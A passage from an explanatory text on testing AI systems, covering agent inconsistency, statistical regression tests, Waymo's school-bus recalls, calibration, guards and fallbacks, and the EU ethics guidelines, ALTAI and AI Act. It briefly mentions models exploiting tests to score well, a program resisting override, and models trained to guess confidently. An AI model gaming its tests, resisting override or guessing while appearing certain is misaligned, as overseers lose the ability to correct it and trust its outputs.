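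Published evidence suggests that agents are often inconsistent. Kraishan's fault-free runs left the simulated service in matching states only 63.3% of the time, but some of the differences may have been harmless. OpenAI's o3 solved at least 28% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified inconsistently or not at all, although flawed tests may account for many of those failures.

Pan and colleagues want developers to report all-of-k results alongside averages. They also regard a model's reasoning as unreliable if its outputs express certainty but contradict each other from one run to the next.

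Probabilities of success also multiply across the steps within a run. Alenezi calculates that an agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. He treats this as an upper limit because one error can lead to others, but an agent that corrects its own mistakes could do better.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

If one run can pass or fail by luck, a test needs several runs and a rule for judging them. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay framework sets a required success rate and calculates a confidence interval from the runs. The agent passes if the whole interval is above that rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive verdict. The table applies such a rule with a required success rate of 80%, using the Wilson interval, which Bhardwaj prefers because it works well for small samples.

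| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60–98% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% | Pass |
| 100 | 85 | 77–91% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 70 | 60–78% | Fail |

A regression test checks whether the new version is worse than the old one by more than some tolerance. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. This estimate matches a case where the tester already knows that the old version succeeds 90% of the time. If the tester has to measure the old version too, the standard formula gives about 214 runs of each version.

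Testing 50 scenarios 100 times each takes 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent, one regression check would cost $25,000 to $75,000, which few teams can afford every time they edit a prompt.

Sequential testing reduces the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one. Each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, to a running score, and each success subtracts ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12. The tester reports a regression if the score reaches 2.89 and accepts the new version if it falls to −2.25. A test that begins with five failures or 20 successes ends there, and the average test takes about 54 runs instead of 100. Fixing both limits in advance keeps the error rates under control, which extending a test after an unwelcome failure would not.

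Bhardwaj reports a saving of 78% from sequential testing in his experiments. He also reduced each run to a "fingerprint", a short list of numbers that describes features such as which tools the agent used. Comparing the fingerprints of the two versions detected 86% of changes in cases where pass/fail results detected none. But a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a loss of quality, so somebody still has to judge whether it is. The experiments' 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each. It is uncertain whether the savings would be as large for agents whose runs cost hundreds of times more.

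Testing many scenarios also produces false alarms. If each of 50 independent scenarios has a 5% chance of raising one, a version that is no worse than the last has a 92% chance of triggering at least one alarm. A team that blocks every version that triggers an alarm would rarely release anything, so it needs a stricter threshold for raising an alarm in each scenario or a second round of runs.

### What a new version fixes and breaks

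A repair to conventional software usually changes a small part of the program. When the programmer of the braking rule added the missing conversion from feet to metres, an engineer could list every other part that used the converted distance and choose tests based on that list. Repairs can still cause new faults, but the engineer has some idea where to look for them.

Retraining adjusts a model's parameters together, and nobody can tell from the new values which images a detector will now classify differently. Replacing a language model with a newer one can also change any output. Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence about an AI system stops being valid when its model, data or tools change, and that developers need to document each change and retest whatever it affects. Replacing a model could mean retesting everything. They would apply the same rule to systems that update themselves,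 treating each update the system keeps as a new version.

Suppose a team tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases. The old version fails 100 and the new one fails 80, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. A case-by-case comparison shows that the new version fixed 70 failures and introduced 50 new ones.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
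| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

McNemar's test uses only the 120 cases on which the versions differ. If neither version were better, each of those cases would be equally likely to favour either one, and the statistic

(70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) = 3.33

would be at least this large about 7% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the team has not established that the new version is better. If each case represents one user, 50 people also meet a failure they did not have before. Some of them may have stopped checking the output because it had always been right.

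Another update might fix 20 failures and introduce none. Its accuracy would also be 92%, but a 20-to-0 split would happen by chance only about twice in a million trials. The two updates have the same overall score, so developers should report newly introduced failures separately.

When a system's results vary from run to run, some tasks that seem to have broken in a new version will have failed by chance. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks, two runs of the same version will differ on about 180 of them, with about 90 changing from fail to pass and about 90 from pass to fail. The team should therefore compare repeated runs of the old version, and rerun the tasks that seem to have broken, before attributing 50 new failures to the new version.

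### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo introduced a failure of this sort into its driverless taxis in 2025. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. Waymo reported to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that some of its cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on too early (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

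The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the system sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. The older feature had not caused this problem before, so testing the prediction method alone might well have missed the failure.

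Waymo released the software widely in mid-September and traced the first known event to 22 September. That day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October in response to a media report of that incident. The agency said the fleet drove about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

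Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritizes keeping out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. At two million miles a week, 12 citations between mid-September and mid-November is about one per 1.4 million miles. Random test driving would need roughly four million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering a failure that rare, but testers could find it far sooner by simulating or staging a stopped school bus.

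Officials had asked about more incidents before Waymo filed the 10 December recall of 3,067 vehicles. In November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. In December, NHTSA used *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to ask for the software version involved in each incident, every relevant design change since March 2020 and the tests Waymo had run. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn the incident count into a failure rate.

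The incidents continued after the update. By mid-January 2026 the Austin district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated one from 12 January. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This looks like a different failure from the one in the recall, so the corrected priority rule could pass a regression test and the incident would still happen. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports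 a further case on 25 March.

NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete. The query is not a finding that the correction failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

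The timing of the incidents doesn't show whether the update helped. If ten incidents had occurred in the two months before an update and 15 in the six months after it, most would have followed the update, but the monthly rate would have halved. If the fleet had also grown, the rate per mile would have fallen further. The later incidents do show that the update didn't eliminate the behaviour, whether the software or the people assisting it caused them.

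### Monitoring after release

Field monitoring, citations, school officials and journalists revealed the school-bus failure, though testing before release could in principle have caught it. Developers of learned systems have to include such evidence in evaluation because both the system and the conditions it operates in keep changing. Little research addresses whether evidence stays valid over time. Mirto and colleagues classified only 14 of their 262 papers as mainly about this question, compared with 105 about behaviour.

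Developers can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it gradually. Suppose a service handles a million tasks a day and gives a new version to 1% of its users. The new version would handle about 10,000 tasks on the first day, so a new failure that affects one task in 10,000 might well not occur that day. A gradual release therefore protects well against common failures, but rare ones may appear only after everyone has the new version.

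Monitoring also needs an oracle, because a detector that misses a pedestrian doesn't report the miss. Developers can watch for data drift, a change in the inputs, without knowing the right answers, for example by recording whether camera images are getting darker. They can't use this method to detect concept drift, which Alenezi defines as a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. If a state changed its rules about passing school buses, the images would look the same as before, so the developers would need new labels or somebody who knew about the new law.

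When monitoring finds a problem, the operator may have to restrict the system before a correction is ready. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers a separate problem with Waymo cars in freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted their operation, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice in November, once because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and once because cars had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. These recalls show that monitoring finds failures, but other people on the road bear the risk until it does.

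### What regression tests still contribute

Mirto and colleagues consider conventional unit and regression tests necessary but not sufficient for agents. Much of an AI system is ordinary code that reads files, checks permissions or passes requests to tools, and tests can still compare that code's output with exact expected results. If an agent must never open a customer's records without permission, a test can check the access control directly, however the model behaves.

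Developers can also check recorded runs without paying for new ones. Bhardwaj proposes doing this for several kinds of test, such as checking whether an agent's past actions broke a rule. Developers who write a new rule can then find out whether the agent has already been breaking it. Recorded runs can't show how a new model would act, because they come from the old one.

A team can turn every failure found in use into a permanent test. For a learned system, one example is seldom enough, so a team that corrects a failure involving school buses needs many test scenes with different buses, roads and light. If the system's output varies between runs, the team also has to repeat each scene. If the system passes a scene 59 times in a row, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that scene is below 5%. These tests can show that an old failure has returned, but they don't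 measure how often the system fails in general.

The tests should cover the people who help the system as well as the software. After the incident of 12 January, a tester could simulate a school bus with flashing lights and a remote assistant who wrongly answers "No". Before running the test, the developers would have to decide whether the car should act on that answer.

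## What the ethics guidelines require and which tests answer it

Somebody has to decide what people may expect of a system before a test can show how far it meets that expectation. For example, tests cannot settle whether a car should obey a remote assistant who gives it a wrong answer. Developers and their customers usually make such decisions for each product. Around 2019, public bodies also began to write down what they expect of AI systems in general.

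One of the best-known attempts came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission set up in June 2018. After more than 500 comments on a draft, the panel presented a text that the European Commission published as *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). It describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and lists seven requirements that range from privacy to environmental well-being. One of them, "technical robustness and safety", covers most of what software testers do. The guidelines bind nobody. ("From ethics guideline to law and technical standards" deals with the rules that do.)

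### Four parts of one requirement

The group divided technical robustness and safety into four parts. One of them, "resilience to attack and security", means protecting a system from people who corrupt its training data, fool or steal the model, or break into the computers that run it. Developers should also consider how somebody could misuse a system that works correctly.

"Fallback plan and general safety" requires an AI system to have a fallback for when something goes wrong. The group's examples are switching from a statistical to a rule-based procedure and asking a human operator before continuing. Greater risks require stronger safety measures.

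Under "accuracy", the group wants systems to make correct judgements, predictions and decisions, especially where they directly affect human lives. When developers can't prevent occasional errors, it asks that the system indicate how likely those errors are.

Under "reliability and reproducibility", a reliable system works properly across a range of inputs and situations, and a reproducible one behaves the same way when somebody repeats an experiment under the same conditions.

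The ethics guidelines use some of these words differently from engineers. Avižienis and colleagues use "reliability" to mean the continuity of correct service, which engineers express as a failure rate or a probability. In the guidelines, "reliability" is closer to what testers call robustness, and no failure rate is specified.

### What the guidelines say about testing

Section 2.1 covers testing directly in a short passage headed "Testing and validating". The group writes that "traditional testing is not enough" because AI systems are non-deterministic and depend on their context.

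The conclusion is right, but non-determinism is a poor reason for it, because conventional software can also vary between runs and an image classifier that never varies still needs a labelled test set. Context is a better reason. The group adds that some failures appear only when a system runs on sufficiently realistic data, which is the problem of distribution shift and operational profiles. The passage doesn't mention that AI systems lack a specification, which is Kästner's explanation of why developers accept wrong outputs from a model at all. This matters more than randomness or context, because a tester with a complete specification could handle both by fairly conventional means.

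Traditional testing is still useful, and the rest of the passage describes what to add to it. Developers must monitor the model during training and use to check that it stays stable, robust and within "well-understood and predictable bounds". Such bounds are much harder to define for the 7.5 million parameters of SMIRK's pedestrian detector than for the speed of a car. The group also wants people to be able to validate how a system makes its decisions, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of inspection infeasible for most learned components.

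Other recommendations are easier to follow. Testing should start early, continue after release and cover the data, any pre-trained models and the environment as well as the whole system. The group asks for several metrics and for testers with varied backgrounds. It also asks developers to compare outputs with policies they defined beforehand, and a conventional program can make that comparison while the system runs.

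The wording on attack testing is weaker. Red teams (people who deliberately try to break a system) and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) "can be considered". A developer could therefore fully comply with the passage without attacking the system, although resilience to attack is the first of the requirement's four parts.

### Dependability in the self-assessment list

The guidelines came with a draft checklist, which organisations tried out in the second half of 2019. The High-Level Expert Group on AI revised it after fifty interviews with companies and two public questionnaires. In July 2020 the group released the revised version as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, which developers fill in themselves.

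The section on technical robustness opens with a definition that was not in the 2019 text. The group now lists two crucial requirements: resilience, meaning that a system stays robust when conditions change, and dependability, which it defines as "the ability to deliver services that can justifiably be trusted". The definition of dependability is almost word for word the one Avižienis and colleagues gave in 2004. The group borrowed the central concept of conventional safety engineering and applied it to systems that learn.

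"Justifiably" is the hardest part of that definition to meet. For conventional systems, most of the justification comes from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to justify trust when the design is opaque. In the dependability perspective, engineers trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems. In the trustworthiness perspective, they try to gain confidence in the component itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby place real systems on a spectrum between the two, and ALTAI has questions that suit both. For example, developers should say whether they planned a duplicate or parallel system and whether they took steps to monitor the model's accuracy.

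ALTAI contains 33 questions on technical robustness and safety, counting sub-questions. Many are more concrete than the 2019 text. They cover whether developers red-teamed the system, have a procedure for outputs with low confidence scores, and have a way to tell when a change is large enough to justify a new safety review. One question covers models that exploit their tests by learning "novel or unusual methods to score well", but it applies only to systems that keep learning while in use. A model can also learn such methods in training, before release.

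Only one of the 33 questions requires a numerical answer, namely how long the developer will supply security updates. The group sets no minimum accuracy or maximum failure rate. It also prescribes no test method, although it mentions red-teaming and penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system.

The guidelines mention completeness only in a question about whether the data is up to date, of high quality, complete and representative of the environment in which the system will work. Developers must identify possible threats, but no question covers how they know that the list is complete or how much of the system the tests exercised. Data can be judged complete only against a list of the situations it should cover.

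The glossary defines an AI system as reliable if it behaves as expected even for inputs "on which it has not been trained or tested earlier". Testers cannot confirm this by checking inputs one at a time, because an input they have tried is no longer untested. They can test a random sample of new inputs and estimate the failure rate for the rest, but they would then need to know what rate is acceptable.

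The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, are shorter. Governments adopted them in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the robustness principle, AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable" safety or security risks. People should also be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that behaves badly. Testers can use "foreseeable use or misuse" as the starting point for an operational profile. The ability to override a system is also easy to test, unless the program resists. (ALTAI puts its question about a "stop button" under human oversight.) But "unreasonable" is no easier to measure than "high", and the principle doesn't separately require accuracy or reproducibility.

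### Which test bears on which part

Developers can still match each part of the 2019 requirement with tests that exist.

| Part of the requirement | Tests that bear on it | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience to attack and security | Attacks adapted to the system's defences; penetration tests of the surrounding code | These testers could not break the system with the effort they report | Whether a better attack would succeed |
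| Fallback plan and general safety | Fault injection; tests of guards on inputs where the model fails | The fallback starts in time for the faults tried | Faults that nobody listed; failures that model and guard share |
| Accuracy | Labelled inputs drawn from an operational profile; calibration checks | The share of right outputs on that distribution, and whether confidence scores match it | Wrong labels; other distributions; whether the share is high enough |
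| Reliability and reproducibility | Tests under changed conditions; repeated runs | How far correctness falls in those conditions, and how much results vary | Conditions nobody sampled; later versions |

Conventional software testing also has gaps like those in the last column, since a conventional program can meet a better attacker or a fault that nobody listed. But for most of the entries, conventional engineers can narrow the gap by reading the code, while developers of a learned system need more data or a cautious design.

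Earlier sections describe most of these tests. The group also demands that a system indicate how likely its errors are and that it have a working fallback, and these two demands need their own tests.

### Checking a system's confidence

Conventional software testing offers little help with the first of these, because a program that compares a distance with 10 doesn't attach a probability to its result. Weather forecasting offers a more useful standard. If a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 30 of them. Statisticians call a forecaster who meets this standard calibrated.

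Most classifiers produce a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each output. A model is calibrated if, for every score q,

Pr[h(x) = c(x) | score = q] = q

where h(x) is the output and c(x) the right answer, as before. To check this, testers sort the outputs into groups with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share of right outputs. Suppose they do so for 1,000 outputs.

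| Average score | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 528 | 88% | 7 points |
| 75% | 300 | 216 | 72% | 3 points |
| 55% | 100 | 56 | 56% | 1 point |

The average gap, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.2 percentage points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error. Even an error of about five points can mislead users. Someone who believed the 95% would expect 30 errors among those 600 outputs but would get 72.

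In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss and colleagues found that this kind of overconfidence was common in the networks they examined, and that a single adjustment removed most of it. They adjusted the temperature, the same setting that controls randomness in language models. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together without changing which answer has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same.

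However, the adjustment depends on the data developers used to choose it. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia, Emily Fertig and colleagues showed that calibration got worse as they corrupted the test images more heavily, even for models that were well calibrated on clean ones. A system's confidence estimates therefore tend to be least accurate in unfamiliar conditions, when users most need them.

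This weakens ALTAI's question about a procedure for low confidence scores, because in its glossary a low score means the system is "not too sure" that an output is correct. That is true only if somebody has checked the scores against the right answers under similar conditions. SMIRK's minimum score of 0.448, for example, can't be read as a 44.8% chance that a pedestrian is there, because the team chose it only to limit false alarms.

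A calibrated system's scores can also be useless for finding errors. If a model is right 80% of the time and gives every output a score of 80%, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from the scores which outputs to check. Testers need to measure both calibration and whether right outputs get higher scores than wrong ones.

### Answering or abstaining

Developers can use a good confidence score to let a system decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In the table above, a system that answers only the questions in the top group is right 88% of the time instead of 80%, but leaves 400 of the 1,000 questions unanswered.

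The best threshold depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, declining is worth nothing and a wrong answer costs k points. A system with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p)k on average by answering, so it should answer only if

p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the system should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many, the threshold is 90%. If it loses none, the system should always guess. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so developers who train models to score well on them also teach the models to guess.

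Bad calibration makes this calculation unreliable. With k = 9, the system in the table would answer all 600 questions in its top group, because its 95% confidence is above the threshold. It would gain 528 points for correct answers and lose 9 × 72 = 648 for wrong ones, so it would do worse than a system that never answers.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures the willingness to guess with a benchmark of factual questions. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current one has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis. Models gain from right answers, lose from wrong ones and pay nothing for declining. As the firm explains in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it also calculates a "hallucination rate":

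wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes right answers and measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, so "guessing rate" is a better name for it.

In autumn 2026, the leading models differed widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's models guessed far less. Huxiu's Chinese report *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its successor, Carbon.

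Developers can change how often a model guesses without changing its accuracy much. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The later 59% doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more, because Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in October and dropped questions that had become too easy. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Carbon guesses 11% of the time at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

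A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much, since one that declines every question has a rate of zero. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the list, 8%, but knows little. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the highest net score of any model, 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so about 12% of Fable's answers are wrong and the other 9% are partial or declined. Its guessing rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, nearly the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

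An imaginary cautious model that gets 40% right and 3% wrong and declines the rest would have a guessing rate of only 5%. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses k points, Fable scores 79 − 12k and the cautious model 40 − 3k. Fable is therefore the better choice unless k is more than about 4.3, which it clearly would not be for trivia but might be for drug doses.

Memorisation seems to have had little effect on the benchmark's scores. Some of its questions are public, so models could have memorised the answers, but across 86 models the average difference between scores on public and private questions was only 0.2 points.

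Letting a model decline to answer still doesn't fully meet the expert group's demand, because declining is a yes-or-no signal and the group wants an indication of how likely an error is. Testing that would require collecting a probability with each answer and comparing it with the results, as in the calibration table.

### Monitors, guards and fallbacks

When a system declines to answer or reports low confidence, it needs a fallback, such as an emergency stop or a call to a human operator. A monitor checks the system's inputs or outputs for signs of trouble, and a guard can also block or replace an output.

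Bloomfield and Rushby use a model of four states to show where these fit: normal operation, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. Engineers can try to keep a system from ever entering the error state, return it to normal before the error causes a failure, or at least make sure that it fails safely, as a train does when it comes to a halt. For learned components, Bloomfield and Rushby rely mainly on the second strategy, using guards. They compare this to the older practice of putting bought-in software of uncertain quality inside a critical system and building protection around it.

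This part of conventional engineering therefore carries over well. Lui Sha described a version of it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the system most of the time, with a simple controller that engineers have verified as a backup. A switch transfers control to the simple one before the system reaches a state from which it could no longer recover. The complex controller can be a neural network, since nobody has to understand how it works.

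Testers have to check that the guard acts early enough. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the guard checks the distance ten times a second and the brakes take half a second to respond, the car can travel another 12 metres before it starts to slow, for a total of 37 metres. A guard that acts 30 metres from an obstacle may therefore detect the danger correctly every time and still let the car hit it.

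ALTAI calls for "tested failsafe fallback plans" that deal with errors from any source. Testers can inject faults to see whether the fallback starts, but they also need to check that it is safe in the situation where it starts. Stopping is a good fallback for a train and often for a car, though less so on a level crossing, and an aircraft in flight can't stop.

In the expert group's second example, the fallback is a person, who can be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus. An operator may also start approving stopped outputs without looking if most alarms are false. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 inputs, and its guard catches 99% of the failures but also stops 1% of the correct outputs. In 100,000 inputs, the guard stops 99 bad outputs and 999 good ones, so about ten in every eleven alarms are false.

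### When the model and its guard fail together

The appeal of a guard lies in multiplication. If a model fails once in 1,000 inputs and its guard misses one bad output in 100, both should fail together only once in 100,000. That is a large improvement for a modest guard, but the calculation is valid only if the guard is no worse on the inputs where the model fails than on any others. The general formula is

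P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(guard misses, given that the model fails)

Suppose instead that all the model's failures occur on a hard 1% of inputs, such as images taken in fog at dusk, and that the guard misses half of those failures.

| | Ordinary 99% of inputs | Hard 1% of inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fails | Never | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Guard would miss a bad output | About 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 | About 1 in 100 |
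| Both fail | Never | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |

The figures for the model and the guard over all inputs are the same as before, but the combined failure rate is 50 times higher. Testers who measured the two parts separately would not notice the increase. They might test the guard by planting wrong outputs on randomly chosen images, find that it misses one in 100, and multiply that rate by the model's failure rate.

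To find the guard's real miss rate, testers have to try it on the model's actual failures. By the 3/p rule, the guard must catch all of about 300 such failures before testers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100. A model that fails once in 1,000 inputs produces 300 failures in about 300,000 inputs. Testers would also need about 300,000 inputs, all without a failure, to show directly that the combined system fails less than once in 100,000 inputs. Splitting the system in two therefore saves no testing unless engineers have another reason to believe that the guard's misses are independent of the model's failures, or can find the model's failures faster than random testing does.

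Identical copies of conventional software can also fail together. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical inertial reference units, so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same program, which could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. According to the inquiry board, the backup shut down first and the main unit then failed for the same reason. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The "duplicated system" that ALTAI suggests would protect against a broken chip, but two copies of a neural network give the same answer to the same image, even when that answer is wrong.

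A guard is more likely to fail independently of the system it protects if it works differently from that system. A radar that measures distance doesn't depend on light, so darkness that blinds a camera need not affect it. Some guards need a learned component, as one that recognises pedestrians probably does. For these, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest diverse sensors, very narrow operating conditions and several layers of protection, the last of which should be conventional. The last layer might be a rule that limits the car's speed whenever visibility is poor, which would reduce the harm if the other layers missed a pedestrian.

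### Whether the requirements are too vague to test

The software engineering project SE-ML found that the guidelines don't specify what people who build AI systems should do. Its researchers reviewed academic and practitioner literature and extracted 14 machine learning practices that address the seven requirements. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had been a member of the expert group, called the guidelines "deliberately vague" in a newspaper article in April 2019.

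For example, one team might run its pedestrian detector through 300 independent scenes without a failure, and another team through 300,000. Both can truthfully answer yes to ALTAI's question about whether they have documented processes for testing reliability. But the first result supports a claim of at most one failure in 100 scenes, and the second a claim of at most one in 100,000. Given either result, two honest assessors could disagree about whether the system is reliable enough, and the guidelines would not help them decide.

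Defenders can reply that a general guideline should set the aims and leave the methods to each field. The expert group wrote that developers need to adapt the guidelines to each application, and that others should explore additions for particular sectors. A common threshold would make little sense, since the 99% accuracy that Kästner considers terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions would be exceptionally good for cancer prognosis. Methods also go out of date. A group that prescribed tests for neural networks in 2019 might well have chosen neuron coverage, and developers would now be raising it even though it is a poor indicator of faults.

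Practical experience gives the reply some support. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021), Markus Borg, Joshua Bronson and colleagues applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system they were developing. They found most of it applicable and recommended domain-specific versions. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that stakeholders had welcomed the guidelines as practical and concrete. This is weaker evidence, because the Commission wrote it before organisations had tried the checklist.

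The reply explains why the group set no thresholds of its own, but not why it never asked developers to state theirs. The group only needed to ask what failure rate they claim, under what conditions, and how many tests support the claim. These questions suit a drug-discovery tool as well as a braking system, and they won't go out of date when test methods change.

Under ALTAI, developers should define risk metrics and risk levels for each use, and match their testing to the reliability that the use requires. A team that did both thoroughly would have written most of a testable specification. But the team assesses itself, may skip questions it considers irrelevant, and doesn't have to show anyone its answers. The expert group also states that it doesn't guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

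## From ethics guideline to law and technical standards

Part of the 2019 requirement is now binding in the EU. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or serve as safety components in medical devices. Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems.

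Nolte and colleagues trace how the wording changed. The ethics guidelines treated resilience to attack as part of technical robustness, and a 2020 Commission white paper still listed it under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's first draft of the law, in 2021, moved attacks to a separate heading, cybersecurity. Recital 27, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, still includes resistance to attack in "technical robustness", apparently a leftover from the earlier wording. The table compares the four parts of the old requirement with the official text, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*.

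| Part of the 2019 requirement | Counterpart in Article 15 |
|---|---|
| Resilience to attack and security | Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance |
| Fallback plan and general safety | Providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness |
| Accuracy | Systems must reach an appropriate level, which providers declare in the instructions for use |
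| Reliability and reproducibility | Systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and withstand errors and faults |

Article 15 weakens two of the expert group's demands. The group called for a fallback plan, but Article 15 treats such a plan as only one way to achieve robustness. Recital 75 gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries, such as its operational design domain. The group also wanted systems to indicate how likely errors are, whereas Article 15 requires only a declared level of accuracy.

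Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, also strengthens the demand for testing. Providers must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand and test high-risk systems against them. The expert group never asked for this. The Act sets no thresholds itself, so providers choose their own.

### Declared accuracy

Suppose a company sells a system that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The company tests it on 10,000 past applications, of which experienced recruiters judged 1,000 suitable. The system recommends 800 of the suitable applicants and 300 of the 9,000 unsuitable ones. Its recommendations match the recruiters' judgments on 9,500 applications, so its accuracy is 95%. But its recall, the share of suitable applicants it recommends, is only 80%.

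Article 15(3) requires the company to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics". Nolte and colleagues read this as leaving the choice of metric to the provider. The company could therefore advertise the 95%, although an employer would learn more from the recall.

The company's technical documentation must also cover accuracy for specific groups of people. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 suitable applicants had taken a career break, and the system recommends 50 of them and 750 of the other 900. Its recall is then 50% for applicants who took a break and 83% for those who didn't.

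A declared figure gives buyers something to check, which ALTAI did not. If the declared rate is 80%, an employer whose own recruiters identify 200 suitable applicants would expect the system to recommend about 160 of them. If it recommends only 130, sampling error is a very unlikely explanation. The provider can reply that the employer's applicants differ from those in the test, so the declaration is of little use unless it also describes the test applicants. The recruiters' judgements are also an imperfect oracle.

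### Errors and faults

Article 15(4) concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. For the recruitment system, the evidence would include fault injection, such as cutting off the applicant database, and tests with damaged inputs. For example, the company could repeat its test with poor scans of the same 10,000 applications.

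| | Clean files | Poor scans |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants recommended, out of 1,000 | 800 | 600 |
| Unsuitable applicants recommended, out of 9,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 73% | 86% |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |

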